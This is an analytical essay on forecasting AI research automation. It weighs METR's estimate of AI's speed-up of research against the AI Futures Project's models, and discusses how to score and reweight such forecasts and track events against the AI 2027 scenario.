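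Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had assigned less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. The three methods had agreed about the Automated Coder, but the model they shared had apparently greatly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

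An outcome that a model gave a 4% chance does not by itself prove the model wrong. A model that makes 20 independent predictions has a 56% chance of at least one miss this unlikely. This miss is more serious because the effect of AI on AI research is central to the model, and the later dates depend on it.

The 1.7 is also an estimate, unlike a benchmark score, which is observed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 4% chance that the true acceleration is at least 1.7. If the analyst thinks METR's findings are five times as likely when that is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 17%. If the findings are 50 times as likely, it rises to 68%. The acceleration due to AI would be only 1.3 if we used METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers and the same 80% share.

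Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's finding would mean for researchers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms and on training compute. If progress overall doubles and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9.
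3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep speeding up just to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about 10.

Kokotajlo's August inputs would have given a coding uplift of about 2.5 by early November. Coding uplift should if anything be larger than the uplift for research as a whole, so Cotra's figure is at least four times the research uplift those inputs imply. But squaring makes the calculation very sensitive to its starting value. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, algorithms would have to improve about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the speed-up in labour would be about 3 before the allowance for harder ideas.

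Cotra notes that the figure of 10 fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. Both figures come from the same company, and staff have reason to be enthusiastic about its products. But one figure is based on benchmark scores and the other on people's impressions, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two analyses of the scores would be.

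### The November methods

In November, Lifland and colleagues changed the milestone to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would replace a company's whole research staff. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

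| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
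| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The August model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line method gives July or September depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The index method gives December if the workers' reports are accurate, and July if AI had no meaningful effect on research until a year ago. Davidson's model assumes a "software-only singularity", in which better AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing faster growth in computing power.

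The first four methods leave out any further acceleration as AI automates more research, so their dates could be too late. The workers' reports could be too optimistic, which would make the dates that depend on them too early.

At least four of the six methods depend on what happened inside Anthropic. The automation figures come from the company itself. The restricted model uses METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the straight-line and index methods both start from the recent acceleration, for which METR's report is the main evidence. The workers' reports are probably a fifth such method. If Anthropic's capability index exaggerates its progress, or if Anthropic is unusual among AI companies, most of the six dates will be too early for the same reason. Because the methods overlap this much, an analyst should give the six together far less than six times the weight of one.

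Restricting the August model also makes the February 2027 date depend on a small and extreme part of a model that had just been seriously wrong. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, under 4% of the simulated futures reached an acceleration of 1.7 or more. The restriction also treats METR's estimate as certain. When the authors also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the rise in the typical simulation that had reached 1.7 by November. The date should have a wide range, since adding one more uncertain estimate changed it.

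The authors published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had not determined why the August model was wrong, so it is hard to say whether the new dates have the same fault.

Other forecasts that appeared that month also share sources with these. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures, the same data as in the third row of the table. Todd found that AI might nearly fully automate the company's research by the end of 2027, "lining up with other methods". Cotra works at METR, though not on this project, and thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

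Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, also doubts how much of the evidence was new. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who had taken that estimate seriously should change their forecast less after METR's report than someone who had ignored it.

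Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible. When growth is close to exponential, small differences in the rate of acceleration greatly change the date, and past observations are too noisy to determine that rate. Without a slowdown, Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

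Ege Erdil's disagreement is larger, since Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation after METR's report came out. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection with broader real-world ability is uncertain. Someone who thinks messy work, experiments or data will limit progress can therefore accept the twofold acceleration and still expect the target to be reached much later.

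### Scoring the components

Nobody can score these forecasts of transformative AI yet, but all the models also predict nearer events. An analyst can record each model's predictions for the next few quarters on measures such as revenue, time horizons and the effect of AI on research speed, and score them as results arrive.

The scores can also change the weights, by the same rule that corrected the linear pool after new evidence. The rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose model A has a weight of 70% and gave a result a 4% chance, while model B has a weight of 30% and gave it a 20% chance. The products are 0.028 and 0.06, so A's new weight is 32% and B's is 68%.

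This rule can compare only the models on the list, and all three authors' versions of the August model had given the November estimate less than a 4% chance. Reweighting them would have favoured the version that gave the estimate the highest probability, but it wouldn't have produced a good model, so the authors had to look for new methods. The rule also treats the result as certain. If METR's figure could easily be 1.3, the analyst should use the probability each model gave to METR *reporting* a figure like this, which would change the weights less.

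Good scores are much stronger evidence for a model's account of current trends than for its threshold for the target, as with the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts.

### Comparing the weights with equal weights

An analyst who chooses weights by judgment should also record the result under equal weights. For Epoch AI's five models, the chance of transformative AI by 2050 is 29% under the staff's weights and 20% under equal weights. By 2030 the figures are 6% and 4%, so even the outcome in 2030 will provide little evidence about whether the staff's weights were an improvement. It will provide more evidence about the choice between the models and the judgment forecasts, whose aggregate figures for that date were 8% and 25%.

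We learn even less from the comparison when the models agree. If three methods give dates within three months of each other, no positive weights can move their average by more than three months. So in August, the weights on time horizon, uplift and revenue had little effect on the median date, and the shared model affected it much more.

A fair comparison also requires every method to forecast the same quantity. The three August methods differ mainly in how they estimate the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, which nobody can observe before the milestone arrives. Their forecasts for next year's capability index would come mostly from the parts of the model they share. Even for methods with distinct short-term forecasts, it could take about twenty outcomes to tell a small advantage from luck, as in the example with two forecasters and equal weights. Doing much worse than the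 equal-weight forecast over a few quarters is a reason to re-examine the weights, but doing slightly better is almost no evidence in their favor.

### Tracking pace against a written scenario

The AI Futures Project has tested *AI 2027* in another way, by measuring how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means that they are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. If the pace stays constant, the new date for a milestone is

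start + (scenario date − start) / pace.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated an overall pace of about 65%. Some of the predictions were:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
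| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted 13 points, while revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. An average of such different results depends heavily on how the analyst weights them. Averaging within categories first and then across them gave a pace of 58–66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

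Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the averages by category because most of their uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, but the choice of average changes the projected date by almost a year. The August calculation puts the scenario's Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. A pace of 84% would move it to May 2027, and a pace of 58% to April 2028.

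The comparison also depends on using the correct trajectory. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, because that curve contained an error. Anyone planning to use this test should publish the exact numbers in advance, along with the weights for averaging them.

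By July 2026 the estimated pace had risen to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. Part of the rise may reflect changes in the grading, since the authors dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power and began to estimate AI's effect on software research separately for public and internal models.

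A constant pace is a strong assumption, because computing power and research staff may grow more slowly in future. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in these inputs, the period ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Further acceleration from AI research would make these dates earlier.

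Written scenarios can also be checked against events that are hard to count. *AI 2027* was broadly right that coding agents would become useful in 2025 while personal assistants struggled to find users. It put the leading company's rivals three to nine months behind, but the top US companies were at most about two months apart. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened by August.

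AI's effect on software research shows how quickly the results of a pace test can change. In August it was far behind most of the scenario's other measures, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The August grading correctly found that most measures were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, but it gave no indication that the measure most important for the later dates would soon be ahead of the scenario.
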